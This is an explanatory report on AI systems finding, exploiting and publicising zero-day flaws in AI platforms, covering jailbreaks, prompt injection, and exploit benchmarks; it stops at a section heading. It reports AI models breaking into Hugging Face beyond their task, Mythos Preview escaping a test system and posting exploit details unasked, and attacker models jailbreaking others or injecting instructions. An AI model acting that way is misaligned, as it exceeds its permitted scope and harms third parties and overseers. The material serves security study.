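# AI systems finding and publicising zero-day flaws in other AI platforms

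## Zero-day flaws and the parts of an AI platform

A zero-day is a flaw in a computer system that the people who could fix it either do not know about or have not yet patched. AI models have become good at finding such flaws, and AI companies run a lot of software that could contain them. One company's AI might find a flaw in another company's AI platform (the model and the applications, servers and accounts through which people use it), and the flaw might become public. Whether that would happen, and who would gain from it, were mostly hypothetical questions until 2026. That year Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, found that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol were far above the earlier trend in writing programs that break into realistic systems. Google identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believes was developed with AI, the first such case it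 had seen. The CVE Program, which runs the public catalogue of known flaws, created the trial *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot* because AI companies may find more flaws, and find them faster, than the catalogue's procedures can handle.

### The vocabulary

A vulnerability, or flaw, is a weakness in a system that lets someone do what the system's security rules forbid, even if those rules were never written down. CERT/CC's *Vulnerability*, a reference page from a long-established US centre for handling reports of flaws, lists programming mistakes, configuration choices, design decisions and unexpected interactions between systems among the causes. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), which use the same test, a bug with no effect on security should not count as a vulnerability.

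An exploit is a working method or program that uses a vulnerability. A proof of concept is an exploit written only to show that the flaw is real. A patch is a change to the software that removes the flaw. A CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) is an entry in the CVE Program's catalogue, with an identifier that everyone can use to refer to the same flaw. An n-day is a publicly known flaw that has a patch some users have not yet installed.

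The "zero" in zero-day is the number of days defenders have had to prepare. *Zero Day Attacks* (Jibunoh, Khanchi and Makanju, 2026) examined 42 documented incidents and two larger collections, of 380 and 892 records, and concluded that attackers used new flaws in familiar ways. The most common flaws were errors in how programs handle memory, one of the oldest kinds. So an AI that finds a zero-day may have found a familiar kind of mistake where nobody had looked, rather than invented a new kind of attack.

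Security specialists define "zero-day" differently, which affects their counts. Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, Google's review of 2025, count a flaw as a zero-day only if attackers exploited it before a patch was public. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Anthropic's flaw-finding programme Project Glasswing, classes a flaw as a zero-day if attackers exploited it on or before the day its CVE appeared, and as an n-day if they exploited it later. Under either definition, a flaw that a researcher reports and no attacker ever exploits is not a zero-day. Jibunoh and colleagues use a broader definition from the US standards institute NIST, which covers any undiscovered or unpatched weakness. This definition suits flaws that AI finds, since researchers often report them before any attack. Google's total of 90 zero-days for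 2025 includes only flaws that attackers were caught exploiting, so it is not comparable with a count of flaws that an AI found by reading code.

### The life of a flaw

Suppose a volunteer project makes a program called Lantern, which organisations install to run language models on their own machines. In March 2025 one of its maintainers (the people responsible for the code) adds a feature for managing models remotely and forgets to check the user's permissions at one point. Nobody notices the flaw until May 2026, when a researcher's AI agent (a model that takes actions with tools over many steps) reads the code and points to the missing check. The researcher confirms on her own computer that a stranger could delete models, and reports the flaw privately to the maintainers. They triage the report, which means working out whether it is right, how severe the flaw is and who should fix it.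 On 10 June they release a patched version, and on 24 June they publish an advisory with a CVE identifier. A hospital that uses Lantern updates the next day, a small company updates in October, and a university laboratory that has forgotten it runs Lantern never updates.

The flaw is a zero-day from March 2025 until 10 June 2026, even after the maintainers read the report. From 24 June it is an n-day, and for the laboratory it remains one indefinitely. Neither term fits well in the two weeks between, when a patch exists but nobody has announced the flaw. Because Lantern is open source, an attentive outsider could read the patch during that time and work out what it fixes.

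Real flaws seldom have such a complete record. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy (2026), in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, tried to reconstruct such timelines from open data for 3,758 flaws with evidence of exploitation. They could date the public disclosure of 98% of the flaws, but they found dated evidence of a patch for only 15.7% and could not date when the vendor was informed for any of them. There is no public installation date either, because each organisation installs a patch at a different time. For 59 flaws, the evidence of a patch clearly came after the evidence of exploitation, by a median of 7.6 days. However, most of those exploitation dates are when a catalogue listed the flaw, and many of the patch dates are when a distributor, not the original maker, shipped a fix. Both can be much later than the events themselves, so this median is a poor guide to how long anyone was exposed. Bonhomme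 and Dulaunoy also cite an older study by Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş, who used data from 11 million computers to identify 18 flaws that attackers had exploited before disclosure. Those attacks had gone on for 312 days on average.

### The layers of an AI platform

Lantern is only one part of what people use when they use an AI. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026), which presents a tool for testing AI systems, divides them into four layers: the infrastructure, the protocol through which an agent calls its tools, the agent's behaviour and the model. That division suits testing a deployment, but a slightly different one is more useful for working out who can repair a flaw, because accounts and bought-in components have their own owners.

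| Layer | One kind of flaw | Who can fix it | Who has to install the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | An input makes the model do what its developer trained it to refuse (a jailbreak) | The developer, by retraining the model or filtering what goes in and out | Hosted model: the developer, once for everyone. Open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download: each user |
| Application and agent tools | A coding agent that should stay inside one folder can change files outside it | The company that makes the application | Website: the company, once for everyone. Program on the user's computer: each user |
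| Serving software, which loads the model and answers requests | A control page does not check who is asking | The software's maintainers | Each organisation that runs it |
| Accounts and cloud hosting | A login system accepts a sign-in that it should reject | The operator of the platform or its cloud provider | The operator or provider, once for everyone |
| Third-party components | A purchased file store lets an outsider run commands | The outside vendor or project | Each customer that runs its own copy, the AI company among them |

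The boundaries between the parts of an AI platform are not sharp. In prompt injection, for example, a model follows instructions planted in the material it reads. This involves both the model and the application that gave it the material and the ability to act.

At the model layer, a developer can fix a hosted model directly, but replacing a downloadable model file does not fix the copies people have already made, including those they have modified and passed on. The file itself can also be dangerous, since some formats allow it to run code when a program loads it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (2026) traced 16,977 vulnerable models and found about 21,000 references to them in more than 5,000 code repositories, with further spread through software packages and fine-tuned copies.

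*Hunting Vulnerability Variants in AI Infra* (Dong, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines 251 published flaws and 688 repositories of software for training, deploying and coordinating AI models. Many of the projects had written their own versions of the same functions, and similar mistakes recurred across them. A patch for one project can therefore leave others exposed, and their maintainers may not realise that the published flaw concerns them. Dong and colleagues built a system of AI agents that starts from a known flaw and looks for similar ones elsewhere. In 20 repositories it found more than 20 vulnerabilities, 11 of which the maintainers have acknowledged.

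A flaw in an AI platform may have nothing to do with AI. One of the flaws that came to light at OpenAI in 2026 was in Artifactory, a file repository from an outside vendor, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). The Hacker News (2026) described another in the software behind the company's public help forum. In such cases the AI company is one of many customers. It can switch off or isolate the component, but it normally has to wait for someone else to write the patch, and publishing the flaw exposes all the other customers too.

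Who has to install the fix also affects whether a flaw is publicly recorded. Under the CVE Program's rules, the organisations that assign identifiers should publish a flaw and give it one if it could cause significant harm, or if anyone besides the supplier needs to act or to assess the risk. They may not refuse merely because the product is a cloud service or an AI system. OpenAI (2025) assigns identifiers for its own products, generally for flaws in software it distributes but not for problems on its own servers. Its policy excludes jailbreaks. A company can therefore repair a serious flaw in a hosted service overnight, for every user at once, and the flaw may never appear in the CVE catalogue. This makes it hard to compare AI companies by counting CVEs, because the count will mostly reflect the software they ship. The count also doesn't show how many products a flaw affects, because products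 that share the same vulnerable code share one identifier.

### Finding, proving, using and publishing

An AI can find a flaw, prove that someone could exploit it, use it against a system without its owner's consent, or make it public. Accounts of AI and security often fail to distinguish these four acts, but evidence of one is not evidence of the others.

A statement that an AI "found" some number of flaws can refer to several different counts. Anthropic (2026) keeps a public dashboard of the flaws that its model Claude has found in open-source software. The dashboard's glossary defines "candidates" as all the distinct crashes or hypotheses that Claude produced, before anyone had checked them. It has separate entries for findings that Anthropic has reported to maintainers, findings that maintainers have acknowledged, and findings that now have a patch. The number of candidates can be far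 larger than the number of patches.

The CVE Program's pilot requires AI companies to supply reproducible evidence and to have a human validate each finding. They must also consider whether the flaw matters in practice. It should not get an identifier if an attacker could reach it only in a setup that is unsupported or has little real-world relevance.

A proof of concept is not an attack, but data on exploitation can confuse the two. Bonhomme and Dulaunoy found that one of their automated collectors had been recording the publication of exploits as exploitation, which accounted for 40% of the exploitation dates in their first measurement. The case of the attacker Google identified is harder to classify, because the exploit existed and the attacker planned to use it widely, but Google thinks its own discovery may have prevented the attack. The case is good evidence that criminals can develop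 zero-day exploits with AI, but much weaker evidence of how much damage they do with them.

Publication means that people beyond the vendor and its partners can learn of the flaw, so a private report does not count. OpenAI asks those who report flaws to keep the details private while it works on a fix, and the CVE Program's pilot likewise has AI companies notify the supplier before disclosing anything. The published material can be a two-line advisory or a complete exploit, which would help an attacker far more.

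### How much the AI decides

In the simplest arrangement, a person chooses the target and directs the AI at it. The Hacker News reported that three researchers at the security firm Hacktron worked this way when they used Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 to take over the accounts of several OpenAI employees. The researchers chose OpenAI as the target, and the AI supplied skill and labour. If such research causes trouble, it can be handled through the law, contracts and professional norms that ordinarily apply to human researchers.

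An AI can also choose a target itself while pursuing a task it was given. OpenAI (2026) reported that its models broke into the AI-hosting company Hugging Face while looking for the answers to a test of hacking skill. Nobody had named Hugging Face as a target, but the models inferred that the answers might be there. Rules about what researchers may attack do little to prevent this, and much more depends on how well the developer confines and monitors the model. People still handled the publicity, as OpenAI reported the Artifactory flaw to its vendor, and OpenAI and Hugging Face told the public.

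An AI would be most involved if it decided on its own to publish a flaw in another company's platform. The nearest recorded case comes from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview and is listed in the AI Incident Database. During a test, the model broke out of a system and, without being asked, posted details of its exploit on obscure but public websites. The system was part of the test, not a rival's product.

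## When a weakness in a model counts as a zero-day

A jailbreak or a prompt injection can be a zero-day only if it is a vulnerability. Most jailbreaks are not zero-days in the sense used for software, because nobody can identify the part of the model at fault and no patch removes the weakness. A prompt injection that makes an agent leak a user's data often does involve a zero-day, but the flaw is usually in the application that gave the model access to the data and a way to send it out.

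Security researchers disagree about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI model. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, describe two positions. One is that AI flaws are special, because attackers exploit rules that a model learned from data rather than instructions that a programmer wrote. The other is that only the outcome matters, so a command that leaks private data reveals a vulnerability whether it passes through a database or a language model. They examined how 264 AI vendors handle reports of flaws and found that only 18% mention AI flaws. The vendors' policies accept prompt injection as a valid report in 10 of 14 mentions, jailbreaks in 3 of 11, and unauthorised access to data in all 9. The numbers are small, but they suggest that vendors care more about the outcome than about whether AI was involved.

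### Four tests

Four questions help decide whether a weakness resembles a software flaw. Does it cross a security boundary? Can someone else reproduce it? Can someone locate its cause? Can a patch remove it? The answer to all four is yes for the flaw in the imaginary program Lantern. A stranger could delete models, the attack worked whenever anyone tried it, the cause was one missing check, and the patch added that check.

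A security boundary separates what a person may see or do from what they may not. OpenAI's CVE policy covers flaws that could compromise the confidentiality, integrity or availability of its systems, software or data. A user who gets a model to write forbidden text has usually compromised none of these. Google rejects jailbreak reports partly because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, as Piao and colleagues found.

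Sometimes a model's refusals are the security boundary. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share the same underlying model. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with strong safeguards against misuse in hacking, and released Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to selected partners. A jailbreak that got past all of Fable 5's safeguards would give the public hacking capabilities that Anthropic meant to restrict, much as a broken login system would.

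Reproducibility is harder to judge for models than for most software, because a model can respond differently to the same input. Meta excludes AI reports that it cannot consistently reproduce. OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty, which pays outsiders for reports of AI-specific risks, accepts an injection that hijacks an agent only if it works at least 50% of the time (OpenAI, 2026). Such rules are a reasonable way to decide which reports to reward, but a poor measure of danger. An attacker who can send a thousand emails may need only ten to work. Some software exploits are unreliable too, so reproducibility alone cannot separate model weaknesses from ordinary flaws.

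A stronger objection is that the weakness has no locatable cause. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* argues that the CVE catalogue exists to track "discrete, fixable weaknesses". Any model is open to adversarial inputs, so an entry saying that one model can be jailbroken would give its users nothing to act on. NVIDIA allows an exception for a model deliberately poisoned during training so that a hidden trigger changes its behaviour, because the fault is then in a particular file, which users can stop using. NVIDIA releases models itself and would benefit from a rule that keeps them out of the catalogue, but I expect the argument to hold whoever makes it.

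Prompt injection is more contested because it involves an application as well as a model. Thacker (2025), in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, estimates that about 95% of the time the real vulnerability is what the application lets the model do after it has followed the planted instructions. Miessler disagrees in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, comparing the problem to the Pope's need to walk among crowds, which is a vulnerability even if he has to accept it. Miessler's broader definition is useful for an organisation counting all its risks. Thacker's view works better for deciding what is a zero-day, because the term depends on whether someone has fixed the flaw, and the application is usually the part that someone can fix.

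### What a fix does to a model

Lantern's patch makes the attack fail every time, whereas retraining a model or filtering its inputs and outputs usually only makes an attack succeed less often. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the US security think tank CNAS, explains why neither method fully works. A model learns from examples which requests to answer and which to refuse. More and better examples reduce its mistakes, but it will still misjudge some inputs.

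The Fable 5 episode in June 2026 shows the benefits and drawbacks of a filter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way to get the model to identify software vulnerabilities despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone because it could not check users' nationalities. Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The classifier stops the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, and Anthropic says it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust to jailbreaks.

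Blocking one known input achieves even less. mbgsec's *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection* (2025) argues that another prompt will appear, often on the same day. This is a practitioner's observation rather than a measurement, and it understates what good defences can do. CNAS reports that by January 2026 testers had spent over 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts on an Anthropic defence without finding a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works for many forbidden requests. They did find narrower ones, so a defence can make an attack much harder without removing the weakness.

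A jailbreak can also become harmless without any fix. Anthropic's draft scale rates cyber jailbreaks partly by how far they take an attacker beyond existing tools. Its example is a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a notorious flaw in widely used software. In December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, the jailbreak would have been serious. Today the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating, because every scanner detects Log4Shell. An unpatched copy of Lantern, by contrast, remains open to attack however good other tools become.

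### Why the same weakness appears in several models

Jailbreaks often transfer from one company's model to another's. CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) reports one jailbreak that affects eight AI services and another that affects seven, each using almost the same wording on every service. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an automated search that altered human-written prompts and found jailbreaks that worked across twelve models, though its main result was for the much older GPT-3.5. Jailbreaks probably transfer because developers train their models on similar text and teach them to refuse in similar ways.

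Mozilla's 0DIN programme, which pays researchers for flaws in generative AI, provides more evidence that jailbreaks transfer between models. Of 31 disclosures in its index, 29 have "Multiple Model" in the title. This probably exaggerates how often jailbreaks transfer. According to 0DIN's *Research* page, the programme scores a jailbreak partly by how many models it breaks, so researchers have a reason to look for ones that work widely.

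If a jailbreak works on several models, it is harder to say when it stops being a zero-day. One developer may retrain its model while the same input still works on five others. 0DIN's terms address this by treating models and applications differently. A vendor that responds gets up to 120 days to fix an application flaw before publication. Model flaws have no deadline, and 0DIN waits to publish them until it judges that they no longer materially affect mainstream models.

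### Three hard cases

The tests give different results for a jailbreak that produces only forbidden text, an injection that leaks data, and an ambiguous report about ChatGPT.

| Case | Crosses a security boundary? | Reproducible? | Locatable cause? | Can a patch remove it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak that yields only forbidden text | Usually not | Often, but not every time | No | No, only make it rarer |
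| Injection that makes an agent leak a user's data | Yes | Varies | Usually, in the application | The leak, yes; the model's tendency to obey planted text, no |
| ChatGPT reply that seemed to contain another user's data | Yes, if the data was real | Not from outside | OpenAI found an issue but did not publish its cause | OpenAI says it fixed the issue |

Specialists can disagree about how to classify a jailbreak that yields only text. CERT/CC published a vulnerability note on the two transferable jailbreaks but rated them low in severity on their own. DeepSeek replied that the supposedly secret information in the example was a hallucination, so it considered the case a traditional jailbreak rather than a flaw in its architecture. Both responses are reasonable, because the jailbreaks deserved a public warning but there was no particular flaw for DeepSeek to patch.

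Injections that leak data are much closer to ordinary vulnerabilities, and some already have CVEs. GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in a public database of flaws, lists one in GitLab, a service for managing code. An attacker could use prompt injection to extract the contents of a private issue, and GitLab has released fixed versions. A more recent example, from August 2026, is in GCVE's *Common Weakness Enumeration*. A crafted prompt could make Amazon's Strands Agents Tools run code without the required human approval, and users could fix this by upgrading.

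In such cases the vendor can close the route the attacker used, even though the model may still obey planted text. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre similarly advised organisations to focus on limiting the impact of prompt injection and said that it may never be fully mitigated, according to Tech Digest's *OpenAI warns prompt injection attacks remain persistent risk for AI browsers*.

In *URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026), a report posted on the bug bounty site Bugcrowd, the researcher Adam Uzonyi describes receiving what looked like a stranger's medical information while using ChatGPT for ordinary purposes. If the information was real, ChatGPT had exposed one user's data to another. But language models also invent convincing details, and nobody outside OpenAI could check the reply against real records.

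The first reviewer closed the report as "not reproducible". After Uzonyi submitted further reports, OpenAI reviewed the issue more broadly and confirmed an underlying technical problem that occurred only in narrow conditions. OpenAI fixed it, the report received the top priority rating, and Uzonyi received $2,000. It is still unclear whether the medical information was real. According to the summary of Uzonyi's account, OpenAI confirmed that it was, but according to a later passage, OpenAI did not. Uzonyi suggests the cause may have been a mix-up in temporary storage or a failure to keep users' uploaded files apart, but has no evidence from inside OpenAI for either.

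This was probably a conventional flaw in the platform, and it would have been a zero-day until OpenAI fixed it. The report's title mentions prompt injection, but Uzonyi acknowledges that nobody planted any instructions. The case is a good argument against relying too heavily on reproducibility. Uzonyi recommends that someone with access to internal logs check such a report before anyone closes it. An outside AI agent looking for leaks would face the same difficulty, because it could not tell a leaked record from an invented one by reading it.

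### One jailbreak, two labels

0DIN and OpenAI would classify the same jailbreak differently. 0DIN's *Claude 4.5 Opus* page lists 39 vulnerabilities, all labelled 0-day. Its *Claude 4.5 Sonnet* page lists 56, with 55 labelled 0-day and one labelled n-day. Neither page defines the terms. 0DIN accepts only original findings that are not yet public, so "0-day" probably means that the flaw was new when the researcher submitted it, not that it is still unpatched.

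The label also has commercial value. 0DIN's *Public Disclosures* page shows 92 public reports and offers paying customers "0-Day Access" to 767 hidden ones. 0DIN's 39 and 55 entries for two Claude models add up to more than the 90 zero-days that Google counted across the whole software industry in 2025, but the totals aren't comparable. Google counted only exploited flaws, and many of 0DIN's entries may be the same jailbreak listed under both models.

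None of these jailbreaks would get an identifier under OpenAI's CVE policy, even if they affected an OpenAI model. The policy also excludes hallucinations and other problems with a model's behaviour or content, and directs people to separate channels for reporting them. Anthropic's bug bounty policy of May 2026 is similar and gives a separate email address for jailbreaks.

The companies still consider jailbreaks important. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that would get GPT-5 to answer ten dangerous questions about biology and chemistry. That is far more than the $500 to $1,000 that 0DIN's *Program Scope* lists for bypassing a model's safeguards. I think it is sensible for OpenAI to exclude jailbreaks from the CVE catalogue but pay well for serious ones, because a CVE is mainly useful to people who need to install a fix.

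The label also affects what people think researchers should publish. In *Thoughts on Prompt Injection OPSEC*, Miessler (2025) responds to a writer who regards the text of an injection as a zero-day that researchers should keep from attackers, and rejects the comparison. If the weakness will never get a complete patch, researchers who wait for one before publishing might never publish.

### AI that finds weaknesses in other models

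AI can already jailbreak other models without human help. In *Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) had four reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, try to jailbreak nine target models. Each attacker received general instructions and one of 70 harmful requests, then talked to the target for ten turns with no further supervision. Three models, two of which also took part in the conversations, scored the target's replies from 0 to 5, giving a 5 only for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow.

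The overall success rate was 97.14%, meaning that for 68 of the 70 requests, at least one attacker got a score of 5 from at least one target. Each request went through 36 such pairings, so any one conversation was much less likely to succeed. Depending on the subject, 2.31% to 7.89% of individual replies scored 5, but a conversation needed only one such reply to succeed.

Results varied widely by attacker and target. DeepSeek-R1 succeeded against at least one target on 90% of the requests, but Qwen3 235B did so on only 12.86%, largely because it tended to reveal its plans to the target. Among the targets, DeepSeek-V3 complied with 90% of requests, GPT-4o with 61.43% and Claude 4 Sonnet with only 2.86%. When Hagendorff and colleagues put the requests directly to the targets, no model gave the most harmful kind of answer more than 4.28% of the time. The attackers clearly helped, but they also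 had many more attempts, so their persuasive skill does not explain the whole difference.

The experiment has other limits. The three judges agreed only moderately on exact scores, and the models all date from 2025 or earlier. The attackers also mostly used kinds of persuasion described in their instructions, so the study is good evidence that AI makes known methods easy to apply, but weaker evidence that AI discovers new kinds of weakness.

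An attacking model does not need to be as capable as its target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024) describes "investigator agents", models trained to find inputs that produce a chosen behaviour in another model. Even investigators with one billion parameters could jailbreak much larger models.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) offers better evidence of new discoveries. Atlas is a browser with an agent that can read pages and act for the user. OpenAI used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to teach a language model to write prompt injections against that agent. The attacking model could test an attack in a simulator and use the agent's reasoning and actions to revise it before committing to it.

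It found strategies that had not appeared in OpenAI's human testing or in outside reports. In one demonstration, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked only for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI retrained the agent against the new attacks and strengthened the safeguards around it, but wrote that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

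OpenAI published no success rate, so readers cannot tell how often the attacker worked or how much the retraining helped. The result shows that a company's AI can find new weaknesses in the company's own product, but an AI attacking another company's agent would probably have a harder time. OpenAI's attacker could read reasoning that OpenAI does not show to outsiders.

Testing a model on its own can also miss weaknesses that appear when it works as an agent. *A Survey on Agentic Security* cites two studies that found agents easier to jailbreak than the models inside them. In another study, attacks on models working as coding agents succeeded 1.6 times as often on average as attacks on the models alone.

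By 2026, attacks that needed no access to a model's internals had become much stronger. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, developed such a method in February. In April the institute found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. It also jailbroke Fable 5 in single exchanges within hours and extended the attack to longer agent tasks within days. Specialists ran these tests, so the results do not show what an AI could have done alone. They do suggest that a defence may withstand long testing with one set of methods yet last less than a day against a newer set.

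## How well AI finds unknown flaws in software

AI models can now find unknown flaws in heavily tested software, and the strongest can do it without an expert's guidance. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes GPT-6 Astra as the first model the company judged able to do this across many well-protected systems. But the evidence is weaker for AI platforms than for browsers and operating systems. Most tests let the model read the source code, and many of the highest scores are for exploiting a flaw that someone else had already found.

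### How an agent looks for a flaw

An agent starts with source code, a compiled program or a running service. It looks for places where the software handles outside input and forms a hypothesis about what could go wrong there, for example that one kind of request skips the permission check. It then writes an input that should trigger the failure and tries it. If nothing happens, it revises the hypothesis or the test. If the software fails, the agent has to work out whether the failure matters for security and whether someone already knows about it.

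Google Project Zero (2024), Google's team for finding zero-days, published excerpts from one such search. Its agent, Big Sleep, used the model Gemini 1.5 Pro to examine SQLite, a widely used database engine. The researchers gave the agent a recent change to SQLite's code and asked it to look for remaining related problems. The agent identified a possible flaw in how SQLite handled certain conditions in database queries. Its first test failed because it relied on an add-on missing from that copy of SQLite. The agent then wrote a new query using a built-in feature instead, and the program crashed. It traced the crash to a function that treated a special value as an ordinary column number, and wrote a report that the researchers considered almost ready to send.

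The agent's original hypothesis was vague, and the flaw it found differed slightly from the one it was looking for. This mattered little because the crash was unambiguous. The researchers had given the agent a copy of SQLite with internal checks switched on, so the program stopped as soon as the mistake occurred.

Searching for flaws suits AI because a model can produce many wrong hypotheses cheaply, and a test can weed them out without a person reading them all. When the evaluation group METR assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 for Anthropic, it found that the model, like other leading ones, is especially strong at tasks with clear measures of success and plenty of objective feedback. METR was studying AI research rather than hacking, but a software crash is also highly objective feedback.

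Logic and permission flaws are harder to confirm than flaws that crash the program. The imaginary program Lantern is designed to let users delete models. When someone without permission deletes one, nothing crashes and the program reports success. The agent can recognise the flaw only if it has the rule for who may delete that model, and perhaps nobody ever wrote that rule down. It may also falsely report a flaw in a function that the maintainers deliberately left open to everyone.

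One way round this is to turn the rule into a test. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes how engineers at the security firm Trail of Bits did this with AI. They ran several implementations of the same protocol on the same inputs and investigated any differences, since one of the programs might be wrong. They also tested software against its specification. Both methods can expose flaws that never cause a crash, but they need a second implementation or a written specification, and an outsider examining an AI company's web application will often have neither.

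Even with good tests, agents produce many false alarms and duplicates. In one Trail of Bits workflow, two AI judges look for false alarms, and further checks remove duplicates before an engineer confirms what is left. Anthropic lowered three totals on its public dashboard in November 2026, partly because it discovered that many of its reported findings duplicated its other findings.

### SQLite and the AI Cyber Challenge

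Google reported the SQLite flaw in early October 2024. The developers fixed it the same day, before the flaw had reached an official release. Google believed this was the first public example of an AI agent finding an unknown, exploitable memory flaw in widely used software.

The usual automated method, fuzzing, feeds a program huge numbers of altered inputs to see what makes it fail. Fuzzing had missed this flaw, and the researchers still didn't find it with another 150 CPU-hours. This doesn't show that AI was better than fuzzing in general, because one of the standard set-ups for fuzzing SQLite left out the affected feature, and another used an older version of the function without the flaw. Google Project Zero itself thought that a fuzzer designed for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The Hacker News' *Google AI "Big Sleep" Stops Exploitation of Critical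 SQLite Vulnerability* (2025) describes a second memory flaw that Big Sleep found later. This one had reached users, and it affected every SQLite version before 3.50.2.

The AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, tested automated systems on a larger scale. Seven teams built systems to find and patch flaws in open-source software, and the rules prohibited human interaction, according to Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that in the August 2025 final, the teams together found 54 of the 63 flaws that the organisers had planted in real programs, and patched 43. In the semifinal a year earlier, teams had found only 37% of the planted flaws.

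The systems also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted, which is more relevant to zero-days. Twelve were in Java software and six in C software. The teams supplied patches for 11 of the Java flaws and none of the C flaws, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task. A successful task could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch or an assessment of someone else's report, and several teams could succeed on the same flaw, so this is not the cost of finding a flaw. The teams spent about $359,000 in total on computing and language models, not counting the two years of work that went into the systems. That comes to about $5,000 for each of the 72 different flaws they found, planted and real. A company that pays outsiders for reports might spend far more than that on one serious flaw.

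### Exploiting a flaw that someone supplies

Finding a flaw and exploiting it require different skills. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that a proof of concept may show only that a bug is reproducible, not that an attacker could do harm with it. To turn a small memory error into control of a program, an attacker normally has to gain several intermediate abilities and get past defences built to prevent this.

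*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) measured the second skill, exploiting a known flaw, with 898 tasks based on real flaws. There were 520 in ordinary programs, 185 in V8 (the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript) and 193 in the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system). For each task, the agent received the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It had two hours to run unauthorised code and retrieve a secret value as proof. An AI judge then checked whether the agent had used the supplied flaw.

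Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks (about 17%) and GPT-5.5 on 120 (about 13%). GPT-5.4 succeeded on 54, and none of the other four models succeeded on more than 15. Standard defences were switched off in these tests. When Wang and colleagues repeated the successful tasks with the defences on, most of the exploits failed.

| Target | Mythos Preview, defences off | Mythos Preview, defences on | GPT-5.5, defences off | GPT-5.5, defences on |
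|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| Total | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

The percentages probably understate what the models could do. Some of the 898 flaws may be impossible to exploit, and each agent had only one attempt. Given six hours instead of two, Mythos Preview was still solving new tasks towards the end, whereas the older Claude Opus 4.6 had made almost all its progress within 30 minutes.

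Willison (2026) notes in *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened* that the benchmark isn't about discovering flaws. But it accidentally produced some evidence about discovery. Mythos Preview retrieved the secret value in another 69 tasks by using a flaw other than the one supplied, and GPT-5.5 did so in another 90. Wang and colleagues read some of these runs and found that the agent had usually noticed a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it had decided that the supplied flaw was unusable and searched elsewhere in the program, sometimes by fuzzing it.

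These cannot be counted as 159 zero-days, because the programs were old versions and the models may have learned about some of their other flaws in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes such a case on a different benchmark, ExploitBench, which uses 41 known V8 flaws. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the supplied flaw, then recalled another published flaw and exploited that instead. OpenAI thinks such knowledge may have inflated Astra's 100% score on the benchmark.

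OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. This test is a much better measure of what Astra can do with unfamiliar flaws. Astra took full control on nearly 40% of attempts at best, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on around 12%, according to ThaiCERT, Thailand's centre for responding to computer attacks. During the test, Astra also found two real zero-days and used them in its exploits, although it had been given other flaws to work on.

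Models have quickly improved at exploitation. Claude Opus 4.6 turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment, Mythos Preview did so 181 times. Mythos 5.1 later succeeded in 245 of 250 attempts. The models started from crashes that Opus 4.6 had already found. They also did not have to escape the sandbox that normally confines a browser process, so this test is no longer hard for the best models.

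Scores on ExploitGym have risen too. Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports a score of 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.5 for security work. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports 42.4% for Astra and 30.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's 42.4% is not directly comparable with Mythos Preview's 17%, because OpenAI used a revised set of 869 tasks and limited how much text Astra could produce, but not how long it could work.

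### Finding flaws that nobody supplied

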